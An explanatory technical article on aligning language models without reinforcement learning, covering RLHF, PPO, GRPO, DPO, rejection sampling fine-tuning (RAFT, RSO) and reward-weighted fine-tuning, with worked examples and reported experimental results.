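# Aligning language models without reinforcement learning by filtering or weighting generated responses by reward

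## RLHF and the reinforcement-learning stage these methods replace

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements about which responses are better, train a second model to predict those judgements with a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. The last stage is the most complicated of the three and normally uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). A family of simpler methods replaces this algorithm with ordinary supervised training. The language model generates responses, the second model scores them, and developers then train the language model either on the best responses alone or on all of them with more weight on the better ones.

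The three-stage recipe became standard with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of earlier models. The supervised stage used roughly 13,000 prompts, the scoring model 33,000, and reinforcement learning 31,000. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

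### A language model as a distribution over responses

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the language model is the policy and a complete response is the action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this setting as much simpler than the usual one in reinforcement learning. When a robot moves, it changes the situation it faces next, whereas a response does not normally determine the next prompt, and one score covers the entire response.

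Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of responses that somebody has chosen in advance. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the chosen response:

L_SFT = −log π(y|x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. A response with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one with probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The loss contains no term for bad responses, which become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. It also gives a mediocre example in the dataset the same weight as an excellent one.

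### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r(x,y). Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that produces the number. People find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten, so the training data consist of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these to scores:

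P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If a labeler preferred response y_w to response y_l, the training loss is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), which falls as the score of y_w rises above that of y_l.

If four sampled responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0, the formula gives a labeler about a 62% chance of choosing A over B and a 95% chance of choosing A over D. Adding 10 to all four rewards would leave both figures unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. The zero point is therefore a convention, and OpenAI's team shifted its scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. D's negative reward is informative only relative to other rewards, such as A's, which is three points higher. The arbitrary zero point matters for any method that turns raw rewards into weights.

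The scores are also noisy. OpenAI's team trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on another group. The models predicted the new group's preferred response 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers who had supplied the training data. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement. But a method that keeps only the top-scoring response treats even a gap like the half point between A and B as a real difference in quality.

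### The objective, and one PPO update

RLHF does not simply maximise the reward. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure will drift towards text that scores well for the wrong reasons. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting point, the reference model π_ref, which is normally the model after SFT:

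maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. If training has doubled the probability of response A and β is 0.1, the penalty on A is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, and its effective reward drops from 2.0 to 1.93. The penalty is much larger for a response that the policy gives often but the reference model almost never gives. The objective has an exact optimum, which reweights the reference probabilities by the exponential of reward, but computing it would require a sum over every possible response, so it has to be approximated from samples.

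PPO is one such procedure. An update goes as follows:

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The trainer records the probabilities that the policy assigned at that moment, π_old.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The reference model supplies the log-probabilities for the KL penalty, which PPO implementations usually subtract token by token.
3. A value model, also called a critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The reward that actually followed, minus this prediction, is the advantage. Leaving the KL penalty aside, if the value model predicts 0.75 for the example prompt, response A has an advantage of 1.25 and D has one of −1.75.
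4. The policy takes a few gradient steps that make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The value model takes gradient steps of its own, towards the rewards that actually followed. The loop then starts again with new responses from the updated policy.

The fourth step contains the device that distinguishes PPO from older methods. Write ρ for the ratio of a token's present probability to its probability under π_old. PPO maximises

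min(ρ · advantage, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · advantage)

where clip holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage receives no further push once it has become 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it. A token with a negative advantage receives none once it is 20% less likely. If a token has moved the wrong way, the full correction still applies.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports a comparison of training with and without limits on how far the policy can move. Each variant was run three times on each of seven simulated robot tasks, and scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random. Raising ε to 0.3 reduced the average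 to 0.70. These were tiny networks controlling simulated bodies, so the results are weak evidence about language models. They do show that repeated gradient steps on old samples can make a policy much worse, and that clipping requires choosing a value for ε.

### What people complain about

The reinforcement-learning loop uses four models: policy, reference, reward and value. Training updates the policy and the value model. A poor value model gives misleading advantage estimates, and changes to the policy make the value model's predictions out of date. *Progressively Label Enhancement for Large Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Xu and Geng, 2024) attributes RLHF's problems with stability and scaling to these interactions between models. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes PPO as considerably less stable and less efficient than supervised learning.

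Critics also object to the amount of tuning PPO needs. Besides the settings that any sampling method requires, it needs a clipping range, a weight on the value loss and a number of passes over each batch. RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best of several sampled responses, has four main settings according to its paper: batch size, the number of responses per prompt, sampling temperature and an optional KL coefficient.

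One somewhat dated complaint about PPO is its memory use. Dong and colleagues point out that PPO typically holds all four models (policy, value, reward and reference) in memory at once, whereas their own method can load one at a time because it generates responses, scores them and trains in separate steps. How much memory this saves depends on the models' sizes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the value model as typically the same size as the policy, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also treats it as a bottleneck. But InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model had only 6 billion and its value model started as a copy of the reward model. The only other full-size model in that case was the reference model.

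The last complaint is that PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from responses the current model has just produced. Lambert says it is common to take one to four gradient steps per batch, after which the model must generate new responses. The training system therefore has to handle both generation and training, and switch between them often. With filtering and weighting methods, a developer can generate a large set of responses at once and train on it afterwards. These methods do not necessarily generate less text, since choosing the best of four responses requires generating all four.

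Simpler methods have not replaced reinforcement learning. In an edition dated November 2026, Lambert judges that it still does better than these alternatives, though the benefit is hard to quantify.

### GRPO and DPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that does not use a value model. The policy samples a group of responses to each prompt, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The four example rewards average 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 1.15, which gives advantages of 1.09 for A, 0.65 for B, −0.22 for C and −1.53 for D. Although response C has a positive reward, training lowers its probability because the reward is below the group's average. GRPO keeps clipping and the KL penalty. Because it removes one of the four models,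 the memory argument against reinforcement learning is weaker than it was in 2023.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes further. It uses the exact optimum of the RLHF objective to rewrite the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so that the policy can learn from preference pairs directly:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a log-ratio in place of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposed it, reports performance similar to or better than PPO-based methods with almost no tuning. DPO discards the size of the difference in reward between two responses. The pair A and B and the pair A and D carry the same label, although one gap is 0.5 and the other 3.0. The loss also depends only on the margin between the two responses, and Lambert describes training in which both become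 less probable and the rejected one's probability falls faster.

### One loss with different weights

Most of the methods that replace the reinforcement-learning stage with fine-tuning fit a single formula. For responses y₁, y₂ and so on to a prompt x, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log π(yᵢ|x)

where the weight wᵢ sets how strongly training pushes on response yᵢ. A weight of zero discards the response, and a negative weight pushes its probability down. The methods differ chiefly in how they set wᵢ and in which model produced yᵢ. For the four example responses, the two simplest rules give these weights:

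| Response | Reward | Plain SFT | Best-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Plain SFT ignores the reward. Best-of-four uses it only to pick the highest-scoring response, so A would receive the same weight whether its reward were 1.6 or 20. Many other rules fall between these two, letting B keep some of its influence and giving D little, none, or a negative amount.

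The origin of the responses matters as much as the weights. If the current model produced A to D, equal weights give training no direction on average, because the gradient of log π(y|x), averaged over a model's own samples, is zero. A single batch would still change the model, but in a random direction. (The same zero-average identity allows reinforcement learning to subtract a baseline from the reward without biasing the result.) SFT on human demonstrations works with equal weights because the demonstrations come from a different and better distribution. A model training on its own output lacks that advantage, so it can improve on average only if the weights differ.

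The formula also shows how similar these methods are to the reinforcement learning they replace. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of the two approaches in its title. Supervised fine-tuning averages the gradient of log π(y|x) over a fixed dataset. Basic reinforcement learning averages the same gradient, multiplied by the reward, over responses from the current policy. Weighted fine-tuning also multiplies the gradient by the reward, but it can keep using the same responses long after the policy has changed.

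Some losses do not quite fit this formula. A few use the probability π(y|x) in place of its logarithm. The gradient of π is π times the gradient of log π, so this multiplies each weight by the response's current probability, and responses that are already likely get most of the weight. Others add a ranking term, which depends on the difference between two responses and raises the probability of one while lowering that of the other. PLE, the method of Liu and colleagues, does both.

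### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Calling these methods alternatives to RLHF can mean that they use no reinforcement-learning algorithm, no reward model, or no fresh sampling during training. For most filtering and weighting methods, only the first is true.

| Method | Reinforcement-learning algorithm | Reward model | Fresh sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO | yes | yes, or a verifier | yes |
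| RAFT | no | yes | yes |
| PLE | no | yes | yes |
| DPO, original form | no | no | no |
| SFT on demonstrations | no | no | no |

A verifier is a program that checks whether a response is correct, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. It can replace the reward model in any method that needs a score, but only for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, RAFT and PLE still require comparison data and a training run to produce a reward model, and any mistake in its scores affects the language model's learned weights. OpenAI's team chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable, and replacing PPO does not remove that problem.

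Dong and colleagues chose to keep fresh sampling. They argue that a fixed dataset would have to cover whatever the best policy might do, which is impractical when the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. As the model improves, its new samples also improve, including the best of them.

Choosing the best of four sampled responses cannot supply a behaviour that none of them shows. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the corresponding limit for reinforcement learning by training models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only when the whole quotation appeared. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress, but one that began at about 0.5% never learned. The paper also found that a reward with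 partial credit for near misses could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produced. A reward model's graded scores might help a filter in the same way, if the scores rise as responses get closer to the desired behaviour and the model is sampled again as it improves.

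## Fine-tuning on only the best-scoring responses

Training under the best-of-four rule is ordinary SFT on response A alone. Most developers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. RAFT, short for Reward rAnked FineTuning, repeats it in rounds:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, 2,048 of them in the original language-model experiments.
2. The current model generates K responses to each prompt. The sampling temperature controls how varied they are.
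3. The reward model scores all K responses, and the trainer keeps the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
4. The current model trains on the kept responses with plain SFT, for two passes in the original experiments.
5. The updated model generates the responses for the next round. The loop ends when the average reward stops rising.

Only the order of the rewards matters here, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect. A developer who wants a KL penalty can subtract it from each reward before ranking. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 for a response that training has made 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start. That would lower A's reward from 2.0 to 1.31 and rank B first, if B's probability had barely changed.

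### The original comparison with PPO

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT in 2023 on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired chatbot answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model that picked the preferred answer in about 75% of validation pairs. RAFT and PPO then started from the same fine-tuned model. In the results below, perplexity measures how little probability a model gives to the dataset's preferred answers, so lower is better.

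| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT) | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 128 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156 |

With eight samples per prompt, RAFT roughly equalled PPO's reward at a lower perplexity. With 32 it also had the higher reward. Seven human judges then compared answers to 100 prompts. They preferred RAFT with K = 32 to the more heavily penalized PPO model on 66 prompts and PPO on 14, with 20 ties. Against the other PPO model the count was 44 to 32, a gap that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 judged that second match 69 to 28 for RAFT. RAFT's answers were about 25% longer, though, and Lambert lists a preference for length among GPT-4's known biases as a judge. (The instructions to GPT-4 did tell it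 to ignore length.)

The two algorithms were not tested under equal conditions. PPO ran out of memory on the team's eight GPUs, so they trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, while RAFT updated the whole model. They also varied RAFT's sampling temperature but left PPO's generation settings at their defaults. The experiment is good evidence that a simple filter could compete with the version of PPO that a small laboratory could run in 2023, but much weaker evidence about PPO at its best.

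### What the model is learning to imitate

Best-of-n sampling is an older technique that involves no training. For each user prompt, the model generates n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. RAFT does this sampling and selection during training instead, so that the model will produce in one attempt the kind of response that previously required n attempts.

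It is possible to calculate how far best-of-n moves a model. Suppose that a response beats a fraction u of everything the model would generate for the prompt. Choosing the best of n samples multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, a response near the very top becomes four times as likely and a median response half as likely. One that beats only a quarter of the others drops to about a sixteenth of its former probability. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winning responses. Among winners the average of log u is −1/n, so the result is

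log n + (n−1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n

This comes to about 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for n = 4, 1.20 for n = 8 and 2.50 for n = 32. Doubling n adds at most about 0.69 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability ½. Best-of-n can at most make the good output certain, which doubles its probability, so the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69. But the formula gives 2.50 at n = 32 and keeps growing with n. It is inaccurate when the n samples are likely to include repeats, as with "What is the capital of France?" It is close to exact when every individual response is improbable,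 so it is a reasonable estimate for long, open-ended answers.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that, by the reward model's scores, the best-of-n response beats a single ordinary sample at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 97% for n = 32. In their worked examples, best-of-n came close to the highest win rate that any policy could reach at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n therefore looks like a sensible target if the reward model scores the best response highest.

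The bound covers one round, but RAFT runs ten or more. If the model imitated the selected responses perfectly, the effect of selection would compound, because the best of four draws from a best-of-four policy is the best of 16 draws from the original. Ten rounds with K = 8 would equal choosing the best of about a billion responses, and the bound would be nearly 20 nats. Actual training falls far short of this. The trained model reached an average reward of only 2.294, whereas the starting model's best-of-32 responses averaged 3.43. SFT on a few thousand top-scoring responses per round evidently transfers only part of the best-of-32 advantage. With K = 8, raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and reduced the reward from 2.143 to 2.029, while perplexity hardly changed.

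### Choosing within a prompt or across prompts

"Keep the best responses" can mean several things when there is more than one prompt. Suppose the example prompt is an easy mathematics question, and A, B and C are correct answers. A second, harder question has four sampled responses, E to H, and only E is correct.

| Question | Response | Reward | Correct | Best per prompt | Best two overall | Every correct response |
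|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 2.0 | yes | keep | keep | keep |
| Easy | B | 1.5 | yes | – | keep | keep |
| Easy | C | 0.5 | yes | – | – | keep |
| Easy | D | −1.0 | no | – | – | – |
| Hard | E | 0.4 | yes | keep | – | keep |
| Hard | F | −0.3 | no | – | – | – |
| Hard | G | −0.9 | no | – | – | – |
| Hard | H | −1.6 | no | – | – | – |

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question several times each, and gets three correct responses to the easy one and one to the hard one. Choosing the best response to each question gives both equal influence. If the two highest-scoring responses are both to the easy question, choosing the best two overall leaves no training examples for the hard one. Keeping every response that a verifier marks correct takes three of the four training examples from the easy question. The last two rules therefore favour questions that the model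 can already answer.

Ranking across prompts has a more basic problem when the scores come from a reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so training does not fix the level of one prompt's rewards relative to another's. Adding 3 to all the rewards for the hard question would fit the comparison data equally well, but it would make E and F the best two overall, and F is wrong. Dong and colleagues rank within each prompt for this reason. They add that ranking across prompts needs fewer samples when the scores are comparable, because one response per prompt is enough.

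One weakness of taking the best response to each prompt is that the model trains on the least bad answer even when all of them are wrong. To avoid this, *RubricHub* (2026), which scores responses against a list of weighted criteria, keeps a response only if it is the best for its prompt and clears a minimum score. Some methods change the minimum during training, as ReST did in 2023. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project that trains models to report on the weather, keeps responses that pass a verifier, but no more than two per question, so that easy questions don't contribute too many. It prefers responses with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then less text.

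A pass mark also changes the model by a different amount than best-of-n does. Beirami and colleagues show that if a fraction p of the model's responses pass, keeping only those gives a KL divergence of log(1/p). That is 0.29 nats for the easy question, with a pass rate of ¾, and 1.39 nats for the hard one, with a pass rate of ¼. The pass mark changes the model most on the questions the model fails most often, but passing responses to those questions are scarce. With graded rewards and a pass rate of ¼, an accepted response beats an ordinary sample 87.5% of the time and takes four attempts on average to find. Best-of-ten has almost the same KL bound and wins up to 91% of the time, but it needs ten samples. A pass mark therefore gives more reward for the same number of samples, while best-of-n gives more for the same KL divergence.

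### Giving hard prompts more samples

The shortage of accepted answers to hard questions has an obvious remedy, which is to sample them more often. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, worked out how much more. Their method averages the gradient over each question's accepted answers, so an easy question with many of them does not count for more. But an average over one or two answers is noisy. The noise contributed by question i is at most Gᵢ²/(pᵢnᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of samples, pᵢ the fraction that the verifier accepts, and Gᵢ the typical size of the gradient from an accepted answer. For a fixed total number of samples, the sum of these terms is smallest when

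nᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ/√pᵢ

For the two questions above, assuming equal gradients and eight samples in all, the easy question should get about three samples and the hard one about five. The expected number of correct answers changes from 3 and 1 to about 2.2 and 1.3, a fairly mild correction. On its own, the formula would also assign many samples to questions that the model cannot answer at all or whose answer key is wrong, so Yao and colleagues add a term that brings nᵢ back towards zero as the acceptance rate approaches zero.

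Neither pᵢ nor Gᵢ is known in advance, so the trainer estimates both from a pilot set of responses and refreshes the estimates every ten training steps. The team tested this on two mathematics models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using a verifier and a variant of RAFT that adds PPO's clipping. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 36.4% with equal sampling to 39.6%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was essentially unchanged, at 49.06% with equal sampling and 49.13% with the new allocation. The smaller model also learned two to four times faster as measured in update steps, which excludes the compute used to generate the pilot responses. These results suggest that the allocation of samples matters more for a weak model, possibly because more of the questions are hard for it.

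The same idea has since spread to reinforcement learning. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of taking four samples for an easy question and 12 for a hard one, instead of eight for each. But GRPO needs a mixture of right and wrong answers, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Very easy questions can therefore need extra samples too, unlike in fine-tuning on only correct answers.

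### Rejection sampling in the statistician's sense

The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means something more precise. A statistician wants samples from a target distribution but can only draw from a simpler one. The method is to find a constant M large enough that M times the simpler distribution is never below the target, draw a sample y, and accept it with probability

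target(y) / (M × simpler(y))

The accepted samples then follow the target distribution exactly. Acceptance is random, so mediocre responses are sometimes accepted and good ones rejected. In best-of-n, whether a response is kept depends only on the other responses in its batch.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, brought the statistical version to language models under the name RSO. Their target is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. Dividing it by the reference probability leaves only the exponential of the reward over β, and the acceptance probability becomes

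exp((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. For A to D on the first pass, with RSO's usual β of 0.5, the probabilities are 1 for A, 0.37 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.002 for D. If β is very large, every response gets through and the result is the reference model again. As β approaches zero, only the top response survives, and RSO turns into the familiar best-of-n filter. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that the filter therefore trusts the reward model completely, with nothing to hold it near the reference model. β lets a developer decide how much trust the reward model deserves.

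RSO samples 64 candidates per prompt, accepts eight, uses the reward model to label pairs of them, and trains on those pairs with a loss like DPO's instead of doing SFT on the accepted responses. In tests on summarization and dialogue with a 770-million-parameter policy, RSO did better than DPO trained on the original human comparisons, according to a separate reward model, language-model judges and human raters. This result supports drawing training pairs from near the target distribution, but it does not show that random acceptance would beat best-of-n in RAFT.

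The two meanings of "rejection sampling" coincide when the target is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. Yao and colleagues point out that the acceptance probability is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A trainer who keeps every response that passes a verifier is therefore doing rejection sampling in the strict sense.

### How developers use it

Meta's Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, is the best-known early example. Meta trained five successive versions with human feedback, using only rejection sampling fine-tuning for the first four and then adding PPO on top. It generated and filtered responses only from the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the best ones. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Dong and colleagues had found that this can work better than training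 a small model on its own samples. Training GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on its own best responses raised its reward from −1.23 to 0.21, while training it on LLaMA-7B's best responses raised it to 0.74.

When Meta repeated this fine-tuning over several rounds, it at first trained each version only on the previous version's samples. The third version became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training set and reported a considerable improvement. Filtering keeps only the responses in the current batch that the reward model scores highest, so abilities that the batch does not exercise can weaken.

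Lambert describes rejection sampling as among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training. Successful versions have generated 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, usually at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, but nobody has published a standard recipe. To check whether the reward scores help, he suggests comparing the run with one that uses randomly chosen responses.

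The step is still used in 2026, often alongside reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for physical tasks, places it between two reinforcement-learning stages. The model from the first stage generates four chains of reasoning per question, and filters, including a check of the final answer, leave about a million examples. The developers then train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples, and the second reinforcement-learning stage starts from that copy. They say they do this because extending reasoning to a large body of questions through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. *Zephyrus-R1* also tests the filter both alone and as preparation for reinforcement learning.

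Whether the step helps depends a good deal on the model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a three-stage recipe in which rejection sampling fine-tuning comes before DPO. Leaving out rejection sampling fine-tuning lowered the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 42.8% to 37.1%, but lowered that of a 27-billion-parameter model only from 79.6% to 78.8%. The larger model had already scored 79.0% before either stage, so there was little room for self-training to improve it.

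Filtering can also make a model worse. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on the first of eight samples to pass a verifier lowered its test score from 0.237 to 0.211. The trained model had done better than the starting model on the development data, but the gain did not carry over to new examples. All the samples came from the frozen starting model, so the experiment tested a single round of filtering, not the repeated rounds used in RAFT.

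### The discarded samples

One objection to this method is that it wastes most of the responses the developer generates and scores. Best-of-four discards three of every four, and RAFT with K = 32 discards 31 of every 32.

A common defence of discarding responses is that a discarded response takes generation time but no training time, and RAFT's running times support this. The original experiment took 5 hours with K = 8, 6.05 with K = 16 and 7.05 with K = 32, while the fastest PPO run took about 8.7, even with LoRA. Larger values of K also needed fewer rounds, 10 to 12 instead of 15 to 18. On those figures, the K = 32 run generated roughly 720,000 responses and the K = 8 run 270,000, so 2.7 times as many responses took only 1.4 times as long. Generation can also run on software built for speed, because it is separate from training.

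However, the returns shrink as K grows. At a temperature of 0.85, final rewards were 2.180, 2.251 and 2.329 for K = 8, 16 and 32. Each doubling of the samples added between 0.07 and 0.08, so every further gain of that size requires twice as many extra samples as the last.

The reply about cost also doesn't address the information lost by discarding scores. B scored nearly as well as A, but the filter discards it along with D.

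## Weighting every response by the exponential of its reward

Exponential weighting does SFT on all the sampled responses, multiplying each one's log-probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is a temperature. RSO, the statistical rejection sampling method, uses the same quantity to set the probability of keeping each response. With exponential weighting, a good second-best response counts almost as much as the best, while a poor response counts very little.

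The exponential comes from the RLHF objective itself. The derivation first finds the ideal policy and then trains a model to imitate it.

### The exact optimum

For one prompt, the RLHF objective is a sum over every possible response:

Σ_y π(y|x) · [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))]

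This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one over all responses. Dividing by its total, Z(x), turns it into a proper distribution:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is then equal to

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π*. If A to D were the only possible responses and the reference model gave each a probability of ¼, the optimal policy at β = 1 would give them probabilities of 0.53, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.03. Adding 10 to every reward would multiply the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point does not affect the optimal policy.

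This formula predates DPO, which made it familiar to people who train language models. appliedAI's page *Direct preference optimization* credits similar results to relative entropy policy search, a reinforcement-learning method from 2010, and its successors.

### Imitating the optimum with weighted SFT

Because π* is too expensive to compute exactly, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, train a model to imitate it, by minimising the KL divergence from π* to the model:

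KL(π* ‖ π) = Σ_y π*(y|x) log π*(y|x) − Σ_y π*(y|x) log π(y|x)

The first sum does not depend on the model. Minimising the rest is ordinary SFT on responses drawn from π*, but the trainer has only responses drawn from π_ref. Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each sample by its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the actual one. In that ratio π_ref cancels, which leaves

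L = −E[ (exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)) · log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π_ref

This is the general weighted loss with w = exp(r/β)/Z(x). The cancellation holds only if the responses were sampled from the reference model. If another model generated them, the same weights train the policy towards that model's distribution, reweighted by exp(r/β), and the reference model no longer affects the target.

The remaining problem is Z(x). It is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so a trainer with several responses to a prompt can estimate it from them. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are

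wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

This estimate is useless with only one response per prompt, because the numerator and denominator are then the same exponential and the weight is 1 whatever the reward.

### Ancestors in robotics

*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) developed an early version of the idea for robots. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms were too slow for a physical machine or required it to try randomly generated policies. Peters and Schaal built on an earlier framework by Dayan and Hinton and reduced learning to regression, fitting the policy to the actions already tried and giving more weight to those that earned more reward. They transformed the rewards before using them as weights, and adapted the transformation during training to speed up learning. They reported that the robot's behaviour changed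 smoothly, "without dangerous jumps in solution space". In their setting each action gets an immediate reward, much as a language model's complete response gets one score.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng and colleagues, 2019) extended this to tasks where rewards arrive over many steps. The algorithm, AWR, alternates between collecting experience and fitting two models by regression: a value model, as in PPO, and the new policy. The policy learns from stored actions with weights of

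exp(advantage/β)

AWR reuses stored data from several earlier versions of the policy. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021), which builds on AWR, describes it as simple and stable, with competitive results on a range of simulated control tasks.

Within a single prompt, AWR's weights have the same proportions as the weights derived from π*, because subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the ratios between exponentials. Across prompts, the two sets of weights differ. For A to D at β = 1, a value model that correctly predicted the average reward of 0.75 would give weights of 3.49, 2.12, 0.78 and 0.17, which add up to 6.6. Four responses that all scored 0.75 would each get a weight of 1, for a total of 4. AWR therefore puts more weight on prompts whose responses vary widely in quality, whereas dividing by Z(x) gives every prompt the same total on average. AWR also works with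 one response per prompt, but it needs a value model, one of the components these methods were supposed to remove.

### How many responses still count

Every weight is positive, but many can be too small to matter. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted responses would average out sampling noise as well as the weighted set does. For weights that add up to one, it is

1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²

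Four equal weights give 4, and a single weight of 1 gives 1. For the example responses:

| Response | Reward | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.993 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Effective sample size | | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.01 |

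At β = 5, exponential weighting is close to plain SFT on all the responses. At β = 0.1, the larger KL coefficient in the RAFT paper's PPO runs, it is effectively best-of-four. How much the lower-reward responses contribute to training therefore depends on β.

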